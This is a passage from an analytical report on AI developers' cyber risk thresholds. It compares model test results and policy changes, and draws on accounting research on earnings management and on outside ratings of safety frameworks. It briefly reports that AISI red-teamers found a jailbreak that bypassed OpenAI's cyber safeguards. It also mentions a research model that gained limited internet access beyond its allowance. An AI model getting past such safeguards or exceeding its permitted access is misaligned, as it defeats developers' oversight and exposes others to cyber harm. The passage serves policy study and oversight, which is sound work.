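| Anterola and colleagues, July 2026 | 2 in 10 | 6 in 10 (newer version) | 0.17 |

The May pair is the best one to use because AISI published both figures in the same report, but it makes the ranking even less certain. In that pair, the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview equals the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview, so the choice of version matters as much as the choice of company. AISI also had two versions of GPT-5.5 before launch, one of which refused fewer requests, and this may explain some of the spread from 1 to 3.

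The average number of steps doesn't distinguish the models either. Anterola and colleagues list 22 for both, but the Mythos Preview figure is the one AISI reported for the first version, not the version that finished 6 times. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that some sceptics of Mythos Preview point to GPT-5.5's similar results on a range of cyber benchmarks.

The test shows that both models can complete the whole attack, because each did so at least once. Failing every attempt is weaker evidence that a model can't. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each scored 0 in 10, but a model that finished one time in five would also score 0 in 10 about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would have needed over 40 attempts with each model. Those extra attempts would only reduce the effect of luck on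 this one network, and AISI's second range, which simulates an industrial control system, might rank models differently. The newer Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 didn't complete it in the tests before its release.

### Why the computing budget has to be fixed

AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. More tokens let a model try more approaches, check more machines and recover from more mistakes. Scores on the range were still rising at the limit, and AISI expected them to keep rising beyond it. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 per cent from raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. They describe the relationship as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same amount to the score.

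A model's score on the range therefore depends on its token budget, and the ranking of two models can change as the budget grows. Suppose one model averages 16 steps at 10 million tokens and gains 4 with each tenfold increase, while another averages 14 and gains 8. At 100 million tokens, the second model leads by 22 steps to 20. This could easily happen, because AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. A company that tested its own model at 10 million tokens and compared the result with a rival's at 100 million would learn very little.

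AISI measures progress over time on a set of shorter tasks, with a far lower limit of 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, but without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the measure. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Someone who saw only the capped result would have concluded that the model couldn't reliably solve the sixth task.

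The rule for counting successes matters in a similar way. OpenAI runs 16 trials on each of its own 15 simulated networks and records a pass if any trial succeeds. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15. With that many trials, a model that succeeds only one time in ten would usually pass. The counting rule also changed GPT-5.5's rank in AISI's hardest narrow tasks. When one success in five attempts was enough, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5 per cent, the highest of any model AISI had tested. On single attempts it scored 66.7 per cent, the second highest. Both figures had wide margins of error.

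Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's cyber threshold states a budget. A model could fall below the threshold in the company's tests but exceed it for an attacker willing to spend ten times as much. Fixing the budget would make the comparison sound, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because criminals and governments wouldn't keep to the testers' limit. Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor based on this range, with the budget fixed at 100 million tokens.

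### The thresholds then in force

OpenAI has two cyber levels, High and Critical, both dating from April 2025. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical, the higher level, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

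Google DeepMind has one cyber level, dating from September 2025. A model reaches it if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues think that this level and OpenAI's High describe roughly the same harm. They also point out that a model can reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's level, which, like the company's biological threshold, depends on added harm.

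Suppose that criminals attempt 10,000 break-ins at small firms each year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The annual damage is $20 million. A new model then automates the whole attack and raises the success rate to 6 per cent, which increases the damage to $60 million. The model has removed a bottleneck, so it plausibly counts as High. But it has added only $40 million of harm, and if "severe" means a billion dollars, it is far below Google DeepMind's level. Now suppose that automation also makes attacks so cheap that criminals attempt 500,000 a year. At the same success rate, the damage is $3 billion, and the same model is well above that level. To decide whether the model reaches its level, Google DeepMind would have to forecast how many criminals will adopt it, which no test on a simulated network can measure.

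The forecast also depends on who can use the model. If only vetted defenders could use it, the number of criminal attempts might hardly change. Google DeepMind's wording leaves unclear whether to estimate the harm before or after such restrictions, and the two approaches could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold in April 2026. Version 2.2 had listed destructive cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and matching safeguards undecided. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits cyber from its table of thresholds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic did not explain the removal. They suggest that the company may have come to think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and add that cyber had never been a formal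 category, only a capability under "active assessment". Removing this unfinished entry was a smaller change than abolishing a working threshold, but it also removed the expectation that Anthropic would finish the entry.

Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview, its most capable hacking model, available to its own staff on the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. That version removed the policy's only reference to cyber, though the timing may be a coincidence. Version 3.1 replaced it on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced the model, and the changes Anthropic lists for version 3.1 don't include a cyber threshold.

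Anthropic does cover cyber offences in its Frontier Compliance Framework, one of the separate documents it uses for its legal obligations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that the framework sorts these offences into tiers of risk, but finds no explicit link between the tiers and thresholds. Someone who compared companies by looking for a "cyber" heading in each main policy would miss this framework.

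Other companies' thresholds, as described in the same paper's January 2026 survey, would apply differently to AISI's result. G42's covers powerful automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage, so an attack on an undefended network could count towards it. Meta's requires a model to break into a corporate network with up-to-date software and good security practice. Completing AISI's range wouldn't demonstrate that, nor would it clearly demonstrate the first form of OpenAI's High threshold, because the range isn't "reasonably hardened". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had set no thresholds.

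### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and below Critical, as it had GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The same label therefore covers GPT-5.5, which completed AISI's range, and two earlier models that had not.

Much of OpenAI's evidence came from a different kind of test, in which GPT-5.5 searched for flaws in real, widely used software, including web browsers. The model ran research campaigns for several days and found credible leads, some of which gave it partial control over the target program, but it didn't turn any of them into a complete working attack. OpenAI counted these results as evidence for High and against Critical.

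OpenAI added to its safeguards for the release. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast filter picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI model checks them and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI may also investigate, restrict or ban accounts that look suspicious. Security professionals who verify their identity can get access with fewer restrictions through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Before launch, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a single technique that got past the protections on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the system, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

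Anthropic restricted access further. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity work. It did this because the model could autonomously find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders could use that ability to repair software, but attackers could use it too if everybody had access. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the cyber chapter of Anthropic's system card, adds that the company monitors use of the model with automated classifiers.

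A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI about access, although anyone comparing their frameworks in early April would have expected the reverse, because only OpenAI's had a cyber threshold. A company without a threshold can evidently still take precautions, so counting thresholds is a poor way to predict what companies will do.

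Still, a threshold would have added some constraint. Anthropic chose to restrict access and could have lifted the restriction at any time without breaking its policy. OpenAI had committed in advance to adequate safeguards for a High model, though it had room to decide what was adequate. Tighter access isn't obviously better, either. OpenAI argues that broad access, with stronger verification for the riskiest uses, helps more defenders and means the company doesn't have to decide centrally who may defend themselves.

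The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that two equally capable models got different treatment because their makers had different rules. AISI's range can't reliably distinguish the models, but both companies relied heavily on their own tests against real software, and their reports of those tests differ. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 couldn't produce a complete attack on the hardened software it tested. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Taken literally, that comes close to the first part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, although "all severity levels" and "many" systems are demanding conditions. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a less clear advantage in finding vulnerabilities.

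So OpenAI might have classed Mythos Preview as Critical and withheld it too, or classed it as High and released it with filters. We can't tell which from AISI's shared test, because the companies based their decisions largely on tests that only one of them had run.

### The thresholds since April

The wording of the companies' policies changed less over the rest of 2026 than their models did. None of the changes Anthropic lists up to version 3.3 of its policy, in May, restores a cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues recorded no such threshold for Anthropic in July, though they were working from an older version of the policy. Their comparison gives OpenAI's levels and Google DeepMind's level in their 2025 wording. The restricted access that began with Mythos Preview had become regular practice by November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and Fable 5.2 to the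 public.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models of a new family as High in cybersecurity, including the low-cost one, with safeguards adapted to what each could do. But the family's first release was narrower than GPT-5.5's. At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. The rating was the same as in April, and the reason for the tighter access came from outside the framework, as it had at Anthropic.

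## Earnings management under principles-based accounting standards

To apply OpenAI's cyber threshold, someone at the company has to decide whether a target is "reasonably hardened", and the company would usually like to release the model. Accountants preparing their employer's accounts are in much the same position. Researchers have studied for decades how accountants use this discretion, mostly under the name of earnings management, which means using accounting judgment or arranging transactions to move reported profit towards a desired figure.

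A rules-based standard sets numerical tests or detailed conditions, while a principles-based standard states an aim and leaves the preparer to judge how to apply it. American standards tend to be rules-based and international ones principles-based, but there are exceptions. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, classify the international standard on share-based payment as rules-based.

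Safety frameworks also mix rules and principles. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reproduces a cyber threshold from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, that is close to a rule. It covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Microsoft's threshold of "meaningful uplift" is a principle.

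### A lease at 89 per cent

A company that leases a machine for most of its working life is in nearly the same position as one that borrowed money and bought it. SFAS 13, the American lease standard for about four decades, therefore required companies to report such a lease as a capital lease, with the machine as an asset and the future payments as a debt. Other leases were operating leases, and their future payments appeared only in the notes to the accounts. A lease was a capital lease if it transferred ownership of the machine to the company, let the company buy it cheaply, ran for at least 75 per cent of the machine's estimated life, or required payments worth at least 90 per cent of the machine's value.

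Suppose a machine is worth $1 million and should last ten years. A company leases it for seven years, which is 70 per cent of its life and so below the 75 per cent line. The company pays $171,000 at the end of each year, and it could borrow money at 8 per cent. The present value of the payments, meaning what they are worth today, is:

$171,000 × (1 − 1.08⁻⁷) / 0.08 = $171,000 × 5.206 ≈ $890,000

The present value of the rent is 89 per cent of the machine's value, so the company has an operating lease and reports no debt for it. If the rent were $2,000 a year higher, at $173,000, the present value would be about $901,000, just over 90 per cent, and the company would have to report the whole amount on its balance sheet. If it had assets of $2 million and debts of $1 million, its debts would rise from 50 to about 66 per cent of its assets. A company that cares about that ratio will ask the leasing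 firm for a contract at 89 per cent, and the leasing firm will gladly agree.

Even these rules depend on estimates. If the company put its borrowing rate at 8.5 per cent, the lease at $173,000 would come to 88.6 per cent and would again stay off the balance sheet. If it expected the machine to last only nine years, the lease would cover 78 per cent of the machine's life and would count as debt whatever the rent.

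Under IAS 17, the international standard of the time, companies instead had to consider whether a lease transferred substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership. A finance director would have trouble persuading an auditor that 89 per cent was much less than "substantially all". At 80 per cent, two honest directors might disagree, and similar leases would then look different in their accounts. IAS 17 also accumulated rules over time. Wynder, Baxter and Laing (2012) note that it came with a list of indicators, many of them introduced to catch leases that companies had structured to avoid reporting the debt.

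Companies did respond to the American thresholds. Hunter and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas, who found that firms with many capital leases cut them significantly and took on more operating leases after SFAS 13 was introduced. In 2016 both standard setters issued new standards that put most leases on the balance sheet, which removed most of the incentive to keep a lease just under the 90 per cent threshold.

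### What managers do under each kind of standard

Managers can misuse principles as well as rules, though the lease example seems to favour principles. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, collected 515 cases in which auditors believed a specific client had tried to manage its earnings. The cases came from 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. Managers tended to structure transactions around precise standards, as with the lease, but under imprecise standards they tended to use the judgment allowed, for example by choosing a convenient estimate, without changing the transaction. Auditors were less likely to correct these attempts than ones that structured a transaction under an imprecise standard or relied on judgment under a precise one.

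*Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses* (Yim, 2013) reports that auditors required an adjustment in 44 per cent of the earnings management attempts they recalled. In 21 per cent they accepted that the client had complied with the standards, and in 17 per cent they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. They allowed the other 18 per cent for other reasons, usually because the amount was too small to matter. So more than half of the attempts went unadjusted even though the auditors suspected them. The sample can't show how common earnings management is, because it contains only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, and auditors may misjudge a client's motives.

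Experiments can hold the transaction constant and change only the standard. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease, with nearly 100 participants according to Brattle Group's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017). The officers were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise standard. They also agreed with one another more, which is surprising because rules are usually defended as a way to make different people reach the same answer. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) restrained officers applying the precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one.

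The likely explanation is that a bright-line rule protects anyone who complies with it. An officer with a lease at 89 per cent can point to the rule, whereas one who relies on judgment has to defend that judgment to auditors and regulators. Hunter and colleagues report that the officers' answers after the experiment supported this explanation. If it is right, the result may not apply to voluntary safety frameworks, because a developer interpreting its own threshold has had far fewer people to satisfy than an American finance chief.

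Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, compared how matched companies from the Fortune Global 500 classified real leases under American or international standards from 2007 to 2009. They describe their result as consistent with the experiments.

Hunter and colleagues then gave a lease case to 135 experienced preparers, over half of them chief financial officers, and varied both the precision of the standard and the period over which the company rewarded its managers. With short-term rewards, the precise standard again led to more decisions that raised current profit, but with long-term rewards it led to fewer. A manager who is paid for later results has reasons to report less profit now, so the precise standard didn't necessarily make anyone more honest in the long-term condition.

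The effect of principles also depends on how clear the evidence is. Hunter and colleagues summarise an experiment by Peytcheva in which participants looked at a picture that could be a duck or a rabbit and were paid more if they called it a rabbit. When the picture was fairly clear, the type of guideline made no difference. When it was ambiguous, fewer of those working under a principle gave the better-paid answer. This is mildly encouraging for judgment-based frameworks, because the evidence on AI models near a threshold is usually ambiguous, but identifying a picture for a small reward is very different from making a release decision worth billions.

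*Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes* (2016) measures how much each firm's accounts depend on principles-based standards in each year. When that dependence is greater, earnings are on average more informative, more persistent and more positively associated with later cash flows. But some managers used the extra discretion to raise reported profits when their firm was close to bankruptcy, issuing shares, growing fast or within reach of a prominent earnings target, which is when readers most need accurate accounts.

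Rules can also reduce comparability directly. *Are Financial Statements More Comparable When GAAP Restricts Managers’ Discretion?* (2023) finds that tighter restrictions are associated with less comparable accounts on average, and that the effect is strongest when the underlying transactions differ. The restrictions make accounts more uniform, so different transactions look too similar.

Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, model a regulator who must choose between one benchmark for all projects and benchmarks that vary with each project's circumstances. The varying benchmarks give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce, because it is hard to prove that a judgment was wrong.

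### The missing small losses

Individual cases of earnings management are hard to prove, so researchers have looked for signs of it in large samples. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) reasoned that if firms reported profits honestly, the distribution would be fairly smooth, with no break at zero. They found fewer small losses and more small profits than expected, as if some firms just below zero had managed their earnings to get above it. They found the same pattern around the previous year's profit.

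Their test sorts firms into narrow bands of profit relative to size and compares the number in each band with the average of its two neighbours. Suppose 300 firms fall in the band just below zero, 400 in the band below that and 600 in the band just above zero. A smooth spread would put about 500 firms in the middle band, so 200 are missing. When the full sample is much larger than any one band, the standard deviation of that gap is roughly:

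√(300 + (400 + 600)/4) ≈ 23

The gap is more than eight standard deviations, too large to plausibly be due to chance. With a hundredth of the firms and the same proportions, the bands would hold 4, 3 and 6 firms. The gap would then be two firms, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Firms could behave identically in both samples, but the effect would be detectable only in the larger one.

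The pattern itself has held up fairly well. Santana and Sarquis (2021), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, repeated the analysis on 38,388 firms from 116 countries between 1996 and 2017. Profits of up to 0.5 per cent of total assets were much more common than losses of the same size, both before and after countries adopted the international standards. They found no consistent gap between how often firms reported small increases and small decreases from the previous year's profit.

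The cause of the gap is more contentious. In *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) looked at discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a firm's ordinary business doesn't seem to explain. If firms used these adjustments to turn small losses into small profits, those with small profits should have made larger adjustments than those with small losses. But both groups had made unusually large ones, and the gap remained among firms whose adjustments had lowered their profit. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have missed some manipulation, but they also list innocent causes, such as employees working harder when a profit is within reach, or stock exchanges preferring to list profitable firms.

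Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, went further and blamed the research methods for the scarcity of small losses. Studies usually divide a firm's profit by its market value so that large and small firms can share one chart. But investors value loss-making firms differently, and if they value them lower, a given loss becomes a larger percentage and moves out of the band next to zero. The choice of firms could also distort the chart. In a 2009 paper, they concluded that researchers need evidence beyond the shape of a distribution to infer earnings management.

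In *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied that the critics had made the gap disappear by weakening the test. The critics had used bands of the same dollar width for every firm, so the smallest firms dominated the count. When the bands were proportional to firm size, the gap reappeared in the three quartiles of larger firms, but the evidence for the smallest quartile was inconclusive. Burgstahler and Chuk also cite Gilliam and colleagues, who found that the gap vanished after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American reporting. Researchers were still scaling profits in the same way, so the change is difficult to explain by statistical method alone.

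Some firms probably do manage their earnings to avoid reporting small losses, while others avoid them by cutting costs or selling harder. A tiny reported profit may therefore be accurate, and even Burgstahler and Chuk accept that the method can't identify which firms managed their earnings.

A single near miss in an AI company's results, such as the uplift of 1.97 that Anthropic measured against a threshold of 2, does not prove manipulation. Suppose that one honest result in twenty falls just short of its threshold. Among twenty honest results, the chance of at least one near miss is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), and system cards contain many more than twenty results. To show manipulation, a researcher would need a large collection of scores with thresholds fixed in advance, and would have to find more scores just below the thresholds than just above. The published record is too small for that,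 and many tests have no stated threshold.

### The same behaviour in a safety framework

Without thousands of reporters, outsiders have to look for other evidence, and what they need depends on the behaviour they suspect.

The closest equivalent to the 89 per cent lease is a weak effort to draw out a model's abilities. The company follows its written procedure but allows few attempts, a small computing budget or poor tools, and the score stays below the threshold. An ordinary shortage of time produces the same result. The best check is for an outsider to repeat the test with more effort. A much higher score would show that the company's test was weak, but not why. It would be more suspicious if the company had tested clearly harmless models thoroughly and limited its effort only on those close to the threshold. Readers could see this pattern if developers published the testing budget for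 every model, and it would help if they fixed those budgets before seeing any scores.

Choosing a favourable baseline is more like choosing a convenient accounting estimate. Amazon's cyber threshold, as reproduced in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, concerns uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so its baseline moves whenever a rival releases a stronger model. A reasonable argument for this is that a criminal could use the rival's model instead. But a company would look bad if it used a 2021 baseline while the results were comfortable, then switched to current tools when they no longer were. A developer could easily settle the matter by reporting results against both baselines.

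Companies can also reword a threshold as their models approach it. Accounting firms can't do this, since somebody else writes their standards, but AI developers write their own. Two of Anthropic's changes were awkwardly timed. It removed its unfinished cyber category just before it announced its strongest hacking model, and in May 2026 it revised its upper biological threshold, which some of its models already met on a literal reading. The biological change has a plausible innocent explanation, since Anthropic had already admitted the flaw in the wording and recorded the revision in a public version history. But a company that wanted to escape its threshold could have done the same.

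Applying both versions of the text to the same models would give better evidence. If an independent panel reached the same verdicts under each, the revision was a clarification, as Anthropic says. If several models moved from "reached" to "not reached", the revision loosened the threshold, whatever the motive. The direction of revisions over several years would also be evidence. If honest revisions were equally likely to tighten or loosen a framework, five in a row would all loosen it about 3 per cent of the time. This is only suggestive, because early thresholds may all have been too cautious for the same reason, and correcting them would produce the same run. A revision that went against the company's interests, for example by delaying a release, would be stronger evidence of good faith than any explanation.

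### A rival's release and the argued safety case

Some of the room for judgment is written into the frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision.

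The reasoning rests on what OpenAI calls marginal risk, the risk its model adds to the risk that already exists. If criminals can get the same help from a rival model without safeguards, strict filters on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest users and stop few attacks. Anterola and colleagues see a danger in the wider pattern because a company with weak or unverifiable triggers puts pressure on the others to match it.

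OpenAI's last condition only partly limits that pressure. Suppose safeguards are scored on an invented scale from 0 to 10, and OpenAI and a second careful company are both at 8 when a careless one releases a dangerous model at 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, both careful companies could drop to 4. Safeguards couldn't keep falling indefinitely, because neither company could go below the careless one, but the least careful developer would still have set the level for everyone.

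No such scale exists. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to decide that another company's model is high-risk and that its safeguards aren't comparable, even though the other company has its own thresholds and publishes little about its tests. Outsiders already find this comparison difficult, so the public acknowledgment is the most useful part of the clause. It would give critics a dated decision and a stated reason to examine.

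Both companies have also moved from fixed conditions towards arguments about safety. OpenAI's original framework tied deployment to a risk score, while the 2025 version requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, which is a matter of judgement. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. OpenAI made the change after it paused training and testing of its most capable models, following an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

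Anthropic made a similar move when it replaced its advance list of tests with an overall argument about risk, citing the pace of AI progress. That is a good reason, and the accounting research gives it some support. A test chosen two years ago may miss what matters about a new model, just as a 90 per cent threshold misses a lease at 89 per cent. An argument can draw on laboratory trials, expert opinion and the strength of the filters, and the developer has to explain its reasoning. But participants in the accounting experiments seem to have shown restraint because they expected an auditor or regulator to challenge their explanation. Developers have less reason to expect such a challenge when only colleagues review a safety case. The study of real firms also suggests that the most care is needed near a threshold. An argument about a model far below the threshold is probably informative, but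 one about a model close to it, shortly before a planned launch, deserves the scepticism that investors apply to a profit one cent above target.

Arguments are also harder to compare than scores. If one company's safety case relies mainly on filters and another's on the model's lack of practical skill, no single score measures both. If each company states what evidence it thinks would defeat its case, a reader can still compare those statements.

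### Restating old verdicts

IAS 8, an international accounting standard, allows a company to change an accounting policy only if another standard requires it or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. The company must disclose what it changed and why, and must normally restate the earlier figures it presents as though it had always used the new policy.

Restating last year's profit under a new accounting method can change whether profit appears to have risen or fallen. Suppose a company reported a profit of $10 million last year, then changed the way it values its inventory and reports $9 million this year. If last year's profit under the new method was $8 million, profit rose by $1 million rather than falling by that amount.

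A change of estimate gets different treatment, because it reflects new information about the world. Carried over to safety frameworks, the distinctions would look roughly like this:

| Kind of change | Treatment under IAS 8 | Counterpart in a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, such as a new way of valuing inventory | Restate earlier figures | A reworded threshold, a different baseline or a new scoring rule |
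| Estimate, such as a machine's expected life | Apply from now on | New evidence about how much models help novices |
| Correction of a material error | Restate earlier figures | A faulty test that understated a model's ability |

An adjustment under OpenAI's rival-release clause would be closest to the second row, since the company would be responding to a change in the world. A change of baseline belongs in the first row, even if it closely resembles an estimate.

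To restate its verdicts, a developer would list the models it judged under the old framework, give the verdict on each under the old and new versions, and explain any differences. Anthropic has said that its earlier arguments also hold under the reworded biological threshold, which is in effect a restatement with no changes. A list of models would let readers check that claim.

Some restatements would be easy. Anthropic has already rescored Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on its updated Virology Capabilities Test, and it could also apply the later definition of "high concern" in its DNA screening test to the designs Opus 5 had already produced. Restating a rating is harder when the categories have changed. OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in 2024, but its current framework has no medium level. The obvious equivalent is "below High", but OpenAI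 has also reworded its definition of High.

The developer would also have to separate the effects of new wording from those of better testing. An old model will often score higher when retested with this year's tools and a larger budget. If the developer retested it and applied the new threshold at the same time, nobody could tell which change had altered the conclusion. The developer should first apply the new wording to the evidence it had when it originally assessed the model, much as IAS 8 bans hindsight in restated figures, and report any retest separately.

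Under IAS 8, companies don't have to restate earlier figures when doing so is impracticable, and AI developers would need the same exception. They can rescore stored answers quickly, but they can't easily reconvene a panel of virologists to ask what it would have concluded under a threshold that didn't exist at the time.

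## Outside scoring of published frameworks

Developers have not restated their old verdicts or agreed on common tests, so outsiders have to compare the documents as written. The simplest approach is to check which topics each document covers. METR keeps a catalogue of this kind, and its December 2025 version tracks nine elements across twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
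|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's files | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of the model's abilities | 7 |

Nine companies have thresholds and nine have conditions for halting deployment, but the two groups differ. Magic has thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment, while Naver has the reverse. Nvidia has neither, though it has conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements.

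A reader can learn much more from a missing element than from one that is present. If a framework has no thresholds, no model can cross one, and anyone can see that without expertise. But the accountability entry covers any intention to set up oversight, so two frameworks can both score twelve out of twelve with very different amounts of oversight.

METR also credits xAI with capability thresholds, although xAI's document describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". The draft contained specific thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. Both versions would receive the same credit in a count of headings.

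### Scoring the text on 65 criteria

A more demanding study scores the same twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It leaves out six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, what it measures and where it sets its thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring after release. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who oversees them and what outsiders get to see.

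The researchers used a checklist to score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. One criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths for biological risks or as economic damage for cyber risks. A description in words is enough. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company may consider doing.

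One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency across companies. Because they were checking existing scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who scored the documents independently. The team published over 100,000 words of reasons, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can check the passage behind a score.

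Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. These scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The six companies with all nine of METR's elements scored between 18 and 34 per cent, and the other six scored between 8 and 18. Counting elements therefore separates the stronger documents from the weaker ones fairly well, but it doesn't separate Anthropic's from Microsoft's, which also has all nine and scored about half as much.

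The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion. That is 20 points above Anthropic's score, which shows how widely good practices are scattered across companies. In governance the figure is 75 per cent, against a median of 20, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying. In risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes thresholds, it is only 39 per cent, so a template assembled from the best existing text on thresholds would still score poorly.

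SaferAI, a non-profit, published an earlier version of the ratings in 2024 that covered all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. The later study covers only the frameworks. The researchers narrowed the scope partly because large companies publish more, which could have given them an advantage, and partly because a system card describes what a company did once, which may not be a lasting commitment. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent.

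The researchers acknowledge that, because of the narrower scope, a company with good practices but a thin document will score too low, and one that writes well but doesn't follow through will score too high. Their example of the second kind is again xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its test results. The criteria also don't assess whether a commitment is any good. A company can earn a high mark for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it in time. The researchers add that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 per cent.

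A high score means that a framework describes much of a sound process. It does not show whether two companies would reach the same verdict on the same model. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, but their frameworks could still lead them to opposite verdicts.

### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Safety frameworks are only one domain, and the others include indicators on military use and whistleblower protection. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven experts then graded each domain from A to F, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute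 averaged their grades.

Anthropic again came first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold.

The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with an average of 2.28, just 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains and every grade counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had three of the 42 grades been one step higher. xAI missed a D− by 0.05.

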